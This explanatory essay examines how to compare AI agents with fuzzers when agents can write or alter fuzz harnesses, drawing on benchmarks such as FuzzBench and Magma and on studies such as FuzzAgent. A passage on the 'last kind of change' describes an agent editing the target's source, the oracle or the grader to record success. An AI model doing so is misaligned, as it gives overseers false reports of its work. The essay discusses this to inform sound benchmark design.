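# Comparing AI agents with fuzzers when the agent can change the test harness

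## What is a fuzz harness, and what can an agent change?

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures such as crashes, which can reveal ordinary bugs or security vulnerabilities. A fuzzer usually needs a harness, a small piece of code that passes each input to the right function in the right form. Researchers comparing fuzzers have usually given them all the same harness, so that any difference in the results comes from the fuzzers. AI agents built on language models now look for the same bugs, but an agent can write its own harness, use it to test a different function or reorganize the whole test run. Whether its score is still comparable with a fuzzer's depends on what it changed.

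### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

Take an invented library that reads files of length-prefixed records. Each record starts with one byte for its type and two bytes for its length, and the contents follow. A record of type N holds a name of at most 64 bytes. A record of type S, a sealed record, wraps another record and ends in a four-byte checksum, a number computed from the preceding bytes so that the parser can detect damage. A harness for this library, in the style of the fuzzer libFuzzer from the compiler project LLVM, could look like this:

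```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>
#include "rec.h"                      /* the library's public header */

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    rec_reader *r = rec_open(data, size);
    if (r == NULL) return 0;
    rec_entry entry;
    while (rec_next(r, &entry) == REC_OK) {}   /* read to the end or an error */
    rec_close(r);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly in the same process, each time with new bytes in `data`. The entry point is the library function to which the harness passes those bytes, here `rec_open`. According to LLVM's *libFuzzer* manual, a harness must tolerate any input, must never exit the process, and should be fast and as deterministic as possible. A harness does not depend on libFuzzer, so other fuzzers can use it unchanged, which makes a comparison on one common harness practical.

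A fuzzer starts from example inputs called seeds. One seed might be a six-byte file with a single name record: the type N, the length 3 and the letters "Ada". The fuzzer mutates the seed by making a small random change, such as flipping a bit or replacing a byte, and then runs the harness on the new file. If it replaces the N with an S, the parser looks for a checksum, finds too few bytes and returns an error.

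Nothing has crashed, but the fuzzer keeps the file because of coverage feedback. When the compiler builds the library for fuzzing, it inserts counters that record which parts of the code run. The most common fuzzers track edges, which GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* defines as transitions from one basic block of code to another. The file with the S took an edge that no earlier input had taken, so the fuzzer adds it to the corpus, its growing collection of inputs, and mutates it again later. It discards inputs that reach nothing new. The gain from this loop can be very large. LLVM's manual includes a toy program that crashes only on an input beginning "HI!", which random bytes would hit about once in 16.8 million tries. In the printed run the fuzzer found the letters one after another, and the last line before the crash stands at input 1,832. (Coverage does not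 deserve all the credit, since libFuzzer also looks at the values that the program compares.)

Now suppose a mutation flips one bit in the original seed's length field, changing it from 3 to 35, although only three bytes follow. If the parser doesn't check the length against the number of bytes left in the file, it reads 32 bytes past the end of the input. In an ordinary build, this often has no visible effect. Fuzzing builds therefore usually include a sanitizer, a set of checks added by the compiler that stop the program and produce a report when a certain kind of error occurs. AddressSanitizer catches invalid memory accesses like this one, MemorySanitizer catches uses of uninitialised memory, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. The sanitizer serves as the oracle, which is the general term for whatever determines that a run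 has exposed a bug.

LibFuzzer then writes the offending input to a file. Anyone can replay it by starting the same program with the file's name as its argument, which makes the program run that input without fuzzing. Security researchers call such an input a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. A benchmark that supplies a reference harness can judge every submitted input by replaying it on that harness.

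### Who writes the harnesses

The largest collection of harnesses belongs to OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for the continuous fuzzing of open-source projects. By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Google provides the machines, the fuzzers and the bug reports. According to *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025), the harnesses usually come from each project's maintainers or from outside developers, who still write most of them by hand despite many attempts at automation. Writing a harness takes knowledge of the target, and Google pays rewards for integrations that reach at least half of a project's code. Google's guidance, *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz*, asks maintainers to keep the harness in their own repository. OSS-Fuzz will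 host an outsider's harness if the maintainers are not interested, but the guidance warns that it may quickly go stale.

The number of harnesses varies widely between projects. In late 2025 OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 139 harnesses on OSS-Fuzz (whose statistics list each one as a "fuzzer"), while the multimedia framework GStreamer had two, which covered about 19% of its code. By December 2024, after GStreamer had been fuzzed continuously for seven years, a GitHub researcher had found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Harness age seems to have a limited effect on coverage. Görz and colleagues followed 342 C and C++ projects and found that average coverage stayed fairly stable over the years, although about 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update.

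A language model can write a missing harness. In November 2024, Google's OSS-Fuzz team announced 26 vulnerabilities it had found with model-written harnesses, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One of them had been in OpenSSL for two decades.

### What a coding agent does differently

A fuzzer repeats one loop hundreds or thousands of times a second and has no access to the meaning of the code. A coding agent is slower and follows few fixed steps. It reads the source, writes a test or a tool, builds it, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes BigSleep, an agent in daily use at Google that reviews new changes to Chrome's JavaScript engine and writes a test case for each bug it finds.

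An agent can also take over the work that fuzzers leave to people. *Orion* (Bazalii and Fleischer, 2025) points out that fuzzers automate generating and running inputs, but people still have to analyse the codebase, configure the harnesses and sort the results. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in July 2026, describes an agent that did nearly all of this in one go. The firm pointed an OpenAI model at zlib, a compression library that experts have reviewed for decades, and asked for a certain class of dangerous bugs without saying how to find them. The model gave up on reading the code and built a fuzzing campaign with sanitizer builds, seeds based on the library's existing edge-case tests, and harnesses at a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits is specific about what the model built, but its claim that a skilled researcher would have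 needed weeks is its own estimate, from a project it runs with OpenAI. The agent in this case was running fuzzers, so "agent against fuzzer" can be a misleading description.

Writers on AI agents use "harness" to mean the software around a language model, which is different from a fuzz harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model, and traces the popularity of that definition to early 2026. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand, such as prompts and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that runs it, but finds that this distinction does not hold in practice. Both meanings of "harness" appear in security work. When Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, writes that its approach to finding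 vulnerabilities "centers on the harness, not the model", it means the software that manages hundreds of model-driven investigations. "Entry point" is also used inconsistently. Harness-writing instructions from Trail of Bits use it for the function that the fuzzer calls, `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`, rather than for the function in the library. From here on, "harness" always means a fuzz harness, and "agent scaffold" means the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and loop.

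### Six kinds of change

Suppose a fuzzer and an agent both work on the record parser, and the fuzzer has only the reference harness above. The agent can depart from the fuzzer's conditions in six ways, listed here from least to most disruptive to a comparison. Whether an input replays on the reference harness is a separate question and doesn't quite follow this order.

The smallest change an agent can make is to write seeds, or a generator that produces inputs, and leave everything else alone. Because it has read the source, it knows how the checksum works and can write a short script that puts correct checksums on sealed records with damaged contents. Blind mutation hardly ever produces such records, because a random four-byte checksum is right about once in four billion tries. The agent can also write longer files than a fuzzer would try. Suppose the parser sizes a table using a 16-bit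 record count, which wraps to zero at the 65,536th record. Empty records take three bytes each, so a file of about 197,000 bytes triggers the bug. LibFuzzer, started without seeds, generates nothing above 4,096 bytes unless the user raises the limit.

All these inputs can be run on the reference harness, and a crash there counts the same for the agent as for the fuzzer. People who run fuzzers give them similar help by hand, with dictionaries of useful keywords or custom mutation code. But the agent's version can replace the fuzzer's own method of coverage feedback and mutation. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gave a coding agent the source of seven Java libraries and their harnesses and had it write input generators. These covered more branches than human-written generators on six of the seven, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Adding coverage feedback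 and mutation to the agent's generators typically increased coverage by less than 3%, which was not significant. The study measured coverage, so it doesn't show how many more bugs such generators would find.

The agent can also make a private instrumented build. It copies the target, changes the copy to make searching easier, and brings back only the inputs it finds. In the record parser, it might delete the line that compares checksums, so that mutated sealed records get through, and add log lines that show how deeply records nest. Fuzzing engineers have long deleted checksum checks. LLVM proposes a standard compiler macro for this, and GitHub's recommended workflow starts with it.

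The log lines are closer to what Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried on a chess program in *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*. Their agents chose which variables mattered, inserted logging into the source, and wrote seeds and mutation code to suit those variables. In two hours, from identical seeds, the system reached 929 times as many distinct board positions as AFL++, a standard fuzzer. However, this was only one program, the system was searching specifically for distinct positions, and AFL++ had slightly higher edge coverage. The experiment shows that private instrumentation can greatly change what a search reaches, but it provides much less evidence about finding bugs.

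An input from the private copy often needs repair before it can be replayed on the reference build. For a sealed record, the agent recomputes the four checksum bytes and checks whether the file crashes that build. Some bugs cannot be reproduced there. In the zlib case, the agent compiled variants of the library to reach code that the default build leaves out, and any bug in that code would be missing from a reference harness built with the default options.

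Orchestration means choosing and scheduling harnesses, fuzzers, seeds, builds and restarts during a run. On the record parser, an agent might start eight fuzzing processes, notice after an hour that none has got past the checksum, stop four of them and restart those with sealed records as seeds. Less computing time then goes into stalled searches. Replay still works as long as the agent schedules only the reference harness, so in that respect orchestration causes fewer problems than a private build. But it makes comparison harder because the score now reflects a combination of tools.

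That problem is familiar from cyber reasoning systems, which autonomously find vulnerabilities and often patch them. Seven finalist teams built such systems for the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *OSS-CRS* that the competition scored whole systems and gave no way to credit individual techniques. Their platform runs several such systems side by side, lets them exchange seeds and PoVs, and caps each one's processors, memory and spending on language models. Without a cap, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour, which makes a plain fuzzer on one core a poor comparison.

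An agent that writes a new harness for a public interface can test code that the fuzzer may be unable to reach. Suppose the library also has a function, `rec_feed`, that accepts a file in pieces as they arrive over a network, and the reference harness never calls it. The agent writes a harness that splits each input into chunks for `rec_feed`, and finds a crash when a record's two length bytes fall into different chunks. Any program that uses `rec_feed` as documented could hit this bug. The reference harness cannot trigger it because it passes the whole file at once to `rec_open`, which parses it without crashing. An input found through `rec_feed` reproduces a crash in the reference harness only if the bug is in code that both functions share, and even then the agent may have to rearrange the bytes.

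The best finds in the zlib case seem to be of this type. The existing OSS-Fuzz harness passes random inputs to zlib's functions for compressed files. The agent's most successful harness instead put those functions into valid states that arise only under backpressure, when the operating system takes data more slowly than the program offers it. Trail of Bits withheld the harness and the findings until zlib had a patched release, so outsiders cannot check them from its post alone. A harness that uses a public interface can still produce false crashes, since it can call the interface in a way that no sensible program would. The same agent found such a crash early on, in a function that expects a callback from its caller, and set it aside as unreachable.

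A new harness that calls an internal function directly can bypass the library's own checks. Inside the record parser, a function `copy_name` copies a name into a 64-byte buffer. It does not check the length, because `rec_next` has already rejected longer names. An agent can call `copy_name` directly with 300 bytes and get a sanitizer report within seconds. This reaches deep code quickly because the input needs no valid headers or checksum, and the target is narrow, which LLVM's manual recommends in general. But the 300 bytes are not a record file. To replay the crash on the reference harness, the agent must build a complete file that carries an overlong name past every check on the way to `copy_name`. If `rec_next` checks the length on every path, no such file exists and the crash is a false positive. If the code for sealed records calls `copy_name` without that check, however, the agent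 can put a 300-byte name in a sealed record, compute the checksum and produce a file that crashes the reference harness, which proves that the internal harness had found a real bug.

The last kind of change alters what the result is supposed to measure, by modifying the target's source, the oracle or the grader. There can be a good reason to change the oracle, because sanitizers miss most logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, if the record parser silently drops the last letter of every 64-byte name, no memory error occurs. An agent will find the bug at once if it adds an assertion that the returned name is as long as the record's length field specifies. The bug may be real, but the same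 file produces no report on the reference harness, which lacks that assertion, so the fuzzer could not have received credit for finding it.

Edits to the source are worse. If the agent deletes the length check in `rec_next` and submits the resulting crash, the bug exists only in the modified program, because the original parser rejects the input. An agent with write access to the grader doesn't need an input, since it can record a success directly. The same edit can be harmless or invalidate the result, depending on which copy of the parser the agent changes. It can remove the checksum comparison from a private copy to help its search, because every find still has to be confirmed on the original. If it removes the comparison from the copy that the benchmark uses for its verdict, a file that the real parser would reject counts as a vulnerability.

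## Why hold the harness fixed, and why not?

The case for a common harness comes from the trouble researchers had comparing fuzzers long before agents could write harnesses. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzing and found problems in the evaluation of every one. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to test whether such problems could change a result, comparing AFL, the usual baseline at the time, with AFLFast, a refinement of it.

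Over 30 runs on `nm`, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program, the median number of crashing inputs was 448 for AFL and 1,239 for AFLFast. A single run of each could have suggested the opposite, because one AFL run found just over 1,200 and one AFLFast run found around 800. Those runs used an empty file as the seed. With a small compiled program as the seed instead, the medians were 23 and 24, and AFLFast's advantage was gone. The ranking also depended on running time, since with another set of seeds AFLFast led after six hours and AFL led after 24, and both leads were statistically significant.

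The oddest reversal came on the video tool FFmpeg, where they also ran AFL with its coverage feedback switched off. Starting from an empty file, this version found no crashes, while full AFL found a median of 382.5. Starting from a single generated video, it found 5,000, while full AFL found 102. Counts of crashing inputs are a poor guide to the number of bugs in any case. On another program, 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs remained after AFL's deduplication, and nine bug fixes stopped all of them from crashing the program.

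Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials with a statistical test, several sets of seeds including an empty one, runs of at least 24 hours, programs with known bugs, and a benchmark for the whole field to share. They made no recommendation about the harness, and their five targets were command-line programs that take a file or some text, with no separate harness to vary. But their reasoning still applies, because if one seed file can reverse a ranking, a harness probably can too. The harness determines which code any input can reach.

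### How far researchers followed the advice

Six years later, *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023. Researchers had largely adopted the advice on running time, with at least one 24-hour experiment in 56% of the papers, but they had not adopted much of the other advice. In 61% of the papers they used no benchmark, and in 63% they ran no statistical test. Some of those who did run a test had only three trials per fuzzer, which is too few for the usual Mann–Whitney U test to reach the customary 5% threshold. Even if all three runs of one fuzzer beat all three runs of the other, a split that clean, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten.

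Outright unequal treatment was rarer, or at least harder to see. The reviewers found that 5% of the papers gave one fuzzer more computing resources than another and 5% gave the fuzzers different seeds, but a further 30% left the distribution of seeds unclear. In half of the eight cases of unequal resources, the new tool got extra time to analyse the program or prepare its seeds, and then the same running time as the other fuzzers. An agent that reads the source for an hour before it starts a fuzzer would have the same advantage unless the hour counted towards its running time. Schloegel and colleagues also warn that their figures leave out manual work, such as careful tuning of one fuzzer's configuration.

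The reviewers tried to reproduce results from eight of the papers, and two of those attempts are relevant to harnesses. One involved PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in more than one language. For one target, its published files contained 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for the fuzzer it was compared with. Before any fuzzing began, PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 edges and the other fuzzer's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that they had used the same seeds for every fuzzer in the actual evaluation, so the example shows only how large the effect of unequal seeds could be. The other attempt involved DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose its mutations and whose paper had won an award. The reviewers replaced the evolutionary part with random choice and found no significant difference in coverage, so they could not attribute DARWIN's advantage over older fuzzers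 to the evolutionary algorithm.

The best argument for holding the harness fixed is that if an agent brings new seeds, a new harness and a new search method all at once and finds more bugs, nobody can tell which of the three was responsible. Schloegel and colleagues do not discuss agents, but they advise researchers to test separable parts one at a time and to state the exact versions of targets, harnesses and fuzzers.

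### Two disputed baselines

Even researchers who set out to correct poor practice can get the setup wrong. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) retested NEUZZ, a fuzzer that trains a neural network to predict which code an input will run and uses the network to decide which bytes to change. In their study, known as MLFuzz, NEUZZ and similar fuzzers fell short of their originally published results. The best conventional fuzzers also outperformed them, even though the neural methods used extra computing resources. Nicolae and colleagues blamed the shortfall from the original results on outdated or incorrect experimental practice in the earlier work.

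NEUZZ's developers made the same complaint in return. *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) lists four errors in the MLFuzz experiments: an initialisation bug, a program crash, a mistake in gathering the network's training data and another in collecting the results. After correcting them, the developers reported that NEUZZ consistently outperformed AFL on programs from Google's FuzzBench benchmark. They have an obvious stake in the answer, and beating AFL doesn't show that NEUZZ can match newer conventional fuzzers. Nicolae and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

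Each side blames the other's experimental setup for the result. One of the alleged errors, the initialisation bug, is closely related to the harness because it was in persistent mode, where one process runs many inputs instead of restarting for each.

An error-free setup can also mislead if the baseline is weak. *LIBAFLGO*, by Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues, studies directed fuzzers, which steer towards a chosen place in the code, such as a recent patch. Researchers had mostly built these on AFLGo, a 2017 derivative of AFL, and compared them with it, although it lacks most of what later made ordinary fuzzers fast. Geretto and colleagues rebuilt three directed methods on LibAFL, a modern fuzzing library. AFLGo's original method did better than the two newer ones, but plain LibAFL, which has no direction, did better overall than any of the three. Compared with plain LibAFL, AFLGo's method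 was significantly faster at exposing a bug in one case and significantly slower in six. The paper calls many of the published gains "imaginary" because they came from removing an inefficiency that a modern fuzzer doesn't have.

They also counted preparation time, which earlier studies had often left out. Beacon, a directed fuzzer, took 35 to 40 hours to build OpenSSL for a single target bug, when it could build it at all, while LibAFL took 14 seconds. They recommend keeping supporting components the same for every fuzzer under test, unless those components are part of the technique being evaluated. They wrote this about program-analysis modules, but the same reasoning supports a common harness. The exception is the weak point, because an agent's developers can argue that writing the harness is part of their technique.

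### What FuzzBench and Magma hold constant

Two benchmarks put much of this advice into practice. FuzzBench, which Google released in 2020 as a free service, takes its harnesses from OSS-Fuzz. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. To enter a fuzzer, researchers write about 100 lines of code that set the compiler options and start the fuzzer. The platform builds each target with those options and gives every trial one processor core and 3.75 GB of memory. By default, each fuzzer gets 20 trials of 23 hours on each of 22 targets. The platform saves the corpus every 15 minutes. A separate worker then runs the saved inputs on another build of the same target, with coverage counters that none of the competing fuzzers uses.

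FuzzBench mainly scores fuzzers by coverage, though it can also count bugs. Metzman and colleagues reason that a fuzzer must run the faulty code before it can find the bug, and that known bugs are too sparse to support a general ranking. Coverage suits fuzzers, but an agent that studied a parser for an hour and produced one file that crashes it would score very badly.

Magma instead scores fuzzers on bugs that its developers plant in advance. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Impact of Magma* that the developers take a recent version of a widely used program, undo the fix for a previously reported bug, and insert a small check at that spot. Magma supplied 25 harnesses, called drivers in Magma, for its original seven targets. The developers took them from the target projects because they thought people who know the code write the best harnesses.

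The inserted check distinguishes two events. A run reaches a bug when it executes the faulty place, and triggers the bug when the program's state there also meets the condition for the fault. Suppose the invented record parser's code for sealed records passes names to `copy_name` without checking their length. A Magma-style check would sit just before that call. A sealed record with a correct checksum and the name "Ada" reaches the bug, and one with a name longer than 64 bytes triggers it. Hazimeh and colleagues add a third category, detection, because a fault can occur without visible failure. To measure it, they replay a fuzzer's crashing inputs on a build with AddressSanitizer.

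For version 1.3 of Magma, AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer ran for 24 hours on nine targets with 127 bugs. Together they reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Because all three used the same harnesses, the spread between 40 and 10 is evidence of a difference between the fuzzers, at least for runs of that length and with those configurations.

The 50 bugs that no fuzzer reached are harder to interpret, because a results table would not distinguish bugs the fuzzers missed from bugs the harness made unreachable. The record parser has one bug of each kind that could end up in that group. Reaching the overlong name in a sealed record requires a correct checksum, which random mutation almost never produces. The reference harness accepts a file that reaches this bug, so a fuzzer that fails to reach it has missed it. No input can reach the crash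 in `rec_feed`, because the reference harness never calls that function.

This does little harm when only fuzzers compete. A bug that the harness cannot reach is missing from every fuzzer's total, so the percentages look worse than they should but the ranking stays the same. Once one competitor can write harnesses, the ranking itself becomes doubtful. Suppose an agent triggers 60 of Magma's 127 bugs where the fuzzers triggered 43, and the additional 17 come from the 50 that no fuzzer reached. We cannot tell from the totals whether the agent searched better with the same harness or wrote a new one that made those bugs reachable.

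A single input that reaches the bug through the reference harness would prove that a better search could have found it. Version 1.3 of Magma has a new mode for building a collection of bug-triggering inputs, which would help. Proving that no input can reach the bug through that harness is much harder. Geretto and colleagues faced this problem with an earlier version of Magma, which does not record which harness can reach which bug. They ran LibAFL for seven days on each suitable harness, repeated this ten times, and kept only the bugs that at least one run had reached, which reduced 138 pairs of harness and bug to 40.

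Discarding these pairs was reasonable for their purpose. They argue that a directed fuzzer only changes the order in which it explores code, so if an ordinary fuzzer runs until it stops finding new code and still can't reach a bug, a directed fuzzer can't reach it either. This argument doesn't extend to agents, because an agent that has read the checksum routine can write a valid sealed record in a minute that ten weeks of mutation might never produce. Some of the 98 discarded pairs could therefore be within reach of an agent using the same harness.

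Reaching a bug doesn't prove that a harness can trigger it, either. If `rec_next` rejects long names on every path, the fuzzer can execute `copy_name` millions of times through the reference harness without ever overflowing the buffer. Some of the 34 bugs that the fuzzers reached but did not trigger may also be impossible to trigger through the harness.

### The case against a fixed harness

There is a strong case for letting an agent write its own harness, though none of these researchers argues for it. The case is an inference from what they and others report about how people use fuzzers.

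Testing a program includes deciding where to test it. Geretto and colleagues estimate that creating a harness, the first of their five phases of fuzzing, takes from a few minutes to several hours, and they note that practitioners will put significant effort into a faster one. A benchmark that supplies the harness starts timing after this work is done. That makes no difference when comparing two fuzzers, because neither could have done the work, but it excludes a large part of what an agent is good for. For example, a comparison using GStreamer's two OSS-Fuzz harnesses would have left about four fifths of the program untested.

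The supplied harnesses are not neutral either. FuzzBench's come from OSS-Fuzz, where people wrote them for fuzzers, so they take a string of bytes and have to be fast. (Magma is a partial exception, since its drivers include ordinary command-line tools such as `xmllint`.) An agent has no particular need for speed, and its natural way to express a test is often a short program that calls several functions in a certain order. If the rules fix the harness, the agent has to translate that program into input bytes, which a fuzzer never has to do. An agent looking for new bugs is at a further disadvantage because fuzzers have already searched the code behind an OSS-Fuzz harness, in some cases for years, and the bugs that remain there are likely to be hard to find.

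An evaluation that bans new harnesses also measures a task that no user would set. In the zlib project at Trail of Bits, the model's most productive step was writing a harness that nobody had asked for. FuzzBench's zlib target is a harness for decompressing data, so FuzzBench's rules would not have allowed that step. Geretto and colleagues insist that an evaluation should resemble a real campaign, because an advantage measured under artificial conditions may disappear in practice, and the same reasoning applies to a disadvantage.

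Defenders of the fixed harness have a good answer to the point about users. Google switched OSS-Fuzz from AFL to AFL++ after AFL++ did well on FuzzBench. OSS-Fuzz already had harnesses and needed a better fuzzer to run on them, and a fixed-harness comparison measures which fuzzer is better in that situation. Many projects are in the same position and need to know which search works better on the harnesses they have.

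If the harness can change, it is also unclear what the agent should be compared with. A fuzzer cannot write a harness, so if each side must build its own, the fuzzer scores zero unless somebody helps it. The agent should then be compared with a fuzzer plus an engineer or a tool that generates harnesses, and the result would depend heavily on the engineer's skill and available hours. Schloegel and colleagues could not measure this manual work even in comparisons between fuzzers. Leaving the fuzzer on its old harness while the agent writes new ones may still show what a project would gain by buying the agent, but it doesn't show that the agent is better at searching.

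A whole-system comparison of this kind instead shows which system finds more real bugs in the project. Somebody has to decide which bugs are real without a common harness, and researchers have a poor record of doing this. Schloegel and colleagues examined 339 vulnerabilities that fuzzing papers claimed under CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws. The software's developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% of them. They had ignored another 20%, and 11% were invalid, for example because the developers did not consider them bugs. The remaining 26% were not yet public, so nobody could check them.

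### Free the search, fix the judge

A third position falls between these two. The agent may do anything while it searches, including writing harnesses, but it must submit an input, and only the reference harness determines whether that input counts. This position is also an inference, drawn from how benchmarks work. FuzzBench lets each fuzzer use its own instrumented build, then measures the saved inputs on a separate build. Magma replays crashing inputs against its own checks. Both benchmarks separate searching from judging the result, but their fuzzers must still search through the supplied harness. Some newer benchmarks for agents drop that restriction.

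The 2024 review gives good reasons not to let competitors control how results are measured. The fuzzer FishFuzz's developers had measured every fuzzer's coverage on FishFuzz's own build, which also counted edges inside the sanitizer's added code. Only FishFuzz had been saving inputs that reached those edges. Schloegel and colleagues found that, on one program, FishFuzz led AFL++ by 8.44% when measured this way and by 1.69% on a standard build. In a paper on another fuzzer, MemLock, the researchers had lowered one target's stack memory limit without saying so in the text. When the reviewers restored the normal limit, MemLock no longer found the crashes reported for that target. Neither case involved a new harness, but an agent that controls its own test environment could make either change by accident.

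In the record parser, holding only the judge fixed gives sensible results for most of what an agent might do. If the agent finds an overflow by calling `copy_name` directly, the overflow counts only if the agent can build a complete file that crashes the original parser through `rec_open`, and false positives do not count.

The drawback of a fixed judge is that it scores the real bug in `rec_feed` the same as a false positive, because no file can demonstrate that bug on the reference harness. The results therefore still apply to only one interface, even though the search is unrestricted. The design is also less strict than a full fixed-harness comparison, in which the search must go through the reference harness too. Because the search covers everything the agent did before it submitted the file, including any fuzzers it ran, a win cannot show that reading code beats mutation.

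The strict version is right for a researcher with a new mutation strategy because it changes one thing at a time. Someone who wants to know whether agents can produce working inputs for a given parser loses little by freeing the search, as long as the agent can't interfere with the judge. A maintainer deciding whether to pay for an agent needs the whole-system comparison, even though it is hard to settle which bugs count as real. The three comparisons can rank the same two systems differently. An agent that finds no bugs through `rec_open` but three genuine ones through `rec_feed` loses on the reference harness to any fuzzer that finds one bug there, but it may still be the better purchase.

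## How much of a result comes from the harness?

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* that changing only the harness can leave coverage the same or multiply it many times over. They built QuartetFuzz, an agent system that writes harnesses and checks them for mistakes before fuzzing begins. They told it only which project and function to test, then compared its harnesses with 100 that people had written for OSS-Fuzz. They ran each harness with libFuzzer ten times, for ten minutes each time, starting from an empty corpus.

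The fuzzer, function, time and seeds were the same within each pair, so any consistent difference had to come from the harness. On average, both sets of harnesses covered 17.7% of lines, but the agent-written harness led by more than two percentage points in 17 pairs and trailed by more than two in 11. It usually led because it called further functions after the one under test or let the input choose the library's options. In four of the 11 pairs where it trailed, it never compiled.

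These human-written harnesses were good ones, though. Sheng and colleagues had audited 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses and chose the 100 from those without faults. They found 53 faults in the rest, and maintainers merged repairs for 35 of them. In one-minute runs, the repaired harness for the output code of libyaml, a library for the YAML file format, covered 14 times as much as the faulty one. A repair in HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, raised coverage about 29-fold, while one in Apache's web server raised it by 2.3%. A single pair of one-minute runs is weak evidence for any exact figure, but chance is unlikely to produce a factor of 14. If a benchmark used one of the broken harnesses, every fuzzer would be held back, and an agent allowed to fix the harness could get much better results without searching any better.

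### FuzzAgent: a whole new set of harnesses

QuartetFuzz had to test the same function as the human harness. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction and gave a group of agents only a library's source code. One agent builds the library, and others collect seeds and a dictionary. Another writes a harness, and AFL++ runs it until the harness crashes, no new code is reached or an hour passes. If there is no crash, another agent looks for the most promising gap in coverage and plans the next harness. If there is a crash, an agent decides whether the fault is in the library or the harness. The cycle repeats for 24 hours.

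A zlib example shows why a fuzzer cannot make up for a call missing from the harness. The harness sets up a compression stream and calls `deflate`, but never attaches the optional gzip header. No input can make the code that writes header data run, because the input only determines what `deflate` compresses. FuzzAgent traced the coverage gap to the missing header and planned a harness that calls `deflateInit2` in gzip mode, then `deflateSetHeader`, then `deflate`.

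The evaluation used 20 C and C++ libraries and five baselines. Four baselines generate harnesses with a language model: Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, PromptFuzz, PromeFuzz and ProteusFuzz. They had up to 24 hours to write harnesses and another 24 hours to fuzz with them. The fifth baseline was the existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, each run for 24 hours on its own processor core. Every system used AFL++ for fuzzing, and all the model-based systems used DeepSeek V3.2. Lyu and colleagues repeated the harness generation five times and the final day of fuzzing five times for each set of harnesses.

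In its 24-hour run, FuzzAgent covered 179,619 branches, 45.1% more than the 123,792 that the OSS-Fuzz harnesses reached. Running plain AFL++ on FuzzAgent's finished harnesses for another day raised the total to 184,840. The gain was uneven across projects. The video library libaom alone contributed about 22,000 of the net gain of 56,000 branches, while on OpenSSL FuzzAgent covered 18,227 branches and OSS-Fuzz covered 35,983. A maintainer can't tell from these totals how much code FuzzAgent's harnesses would cover that the existing ones don't, because the totals don't measure the overlap between the two sets of branches.

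Some of the 45% lead comes from inputs rather than harnesses, because the baselines used OSS-Fuzz's seeds and dictionaries while FuzzAgent gathered its own. Lyu and colleagues tested this by swapping the inputs on FuzzAgent's harnesses in five-hour runs. Compared with OSS-Fuzz's inputs, the runs covered 2.5% more branches with the agents' seeds and 13.9% more with their dictionaries. Better inputs therefore probably account for well under half of the lead.

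Two ablation experiments each removed one component of the system. Without the agent that analyses coverage gaps, the total fell to 146,508 branches, still 18% above OSS-Fuzz. The other ablation comes closer to isolating the quality of the harness code. For each library, the system wrote twenty harnesses for randomly chosen functions, ten with instructions to trace what those functions depend on, such as objects that must exist first, and ten without. After five hours of fuzzing, the harnesses written with those instructions had covered an average of 4,585 branches each, compared with 2,248 for those written without them. Replacing DeepSeek V3.2 with a newer model, GLM-5.2, raised the system's total by 18%, so a FuzzAgent score also depends on the model that wrote the harnesses.

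Lyu and colleagues measured how much coverage varied between repeated trials, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). When AFL++ ran repeatedly on one set of FuzzAgent's harnesses, coverage varied by 1.28%. When the agents wrote a new set each time, it varied by 10.07%, and by 28% on OpenSSL. Someone who followed the usual advice to repeat fuzzing runs, and did twenty on a single set of harnesses, would therefore get a precise average for that set but little information about the next. PromeFuzz's developers had generated harnesses once per library and reported 1.22 times PromptFuzz's coverage. Lyu and colleagues used five generations and got 0.95 times PromptFuzz's coverage, and they attribute the difference to this variation between harness sets.

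FuzzAgent also found 102 bugs that Lyu and colleagues count as genuine rather than as harness errors, while the OSS-Fuzz harnesses found none. The zero is unsurprising, since Google has been running those harnesses continuously.

### When the harness controls the measurement

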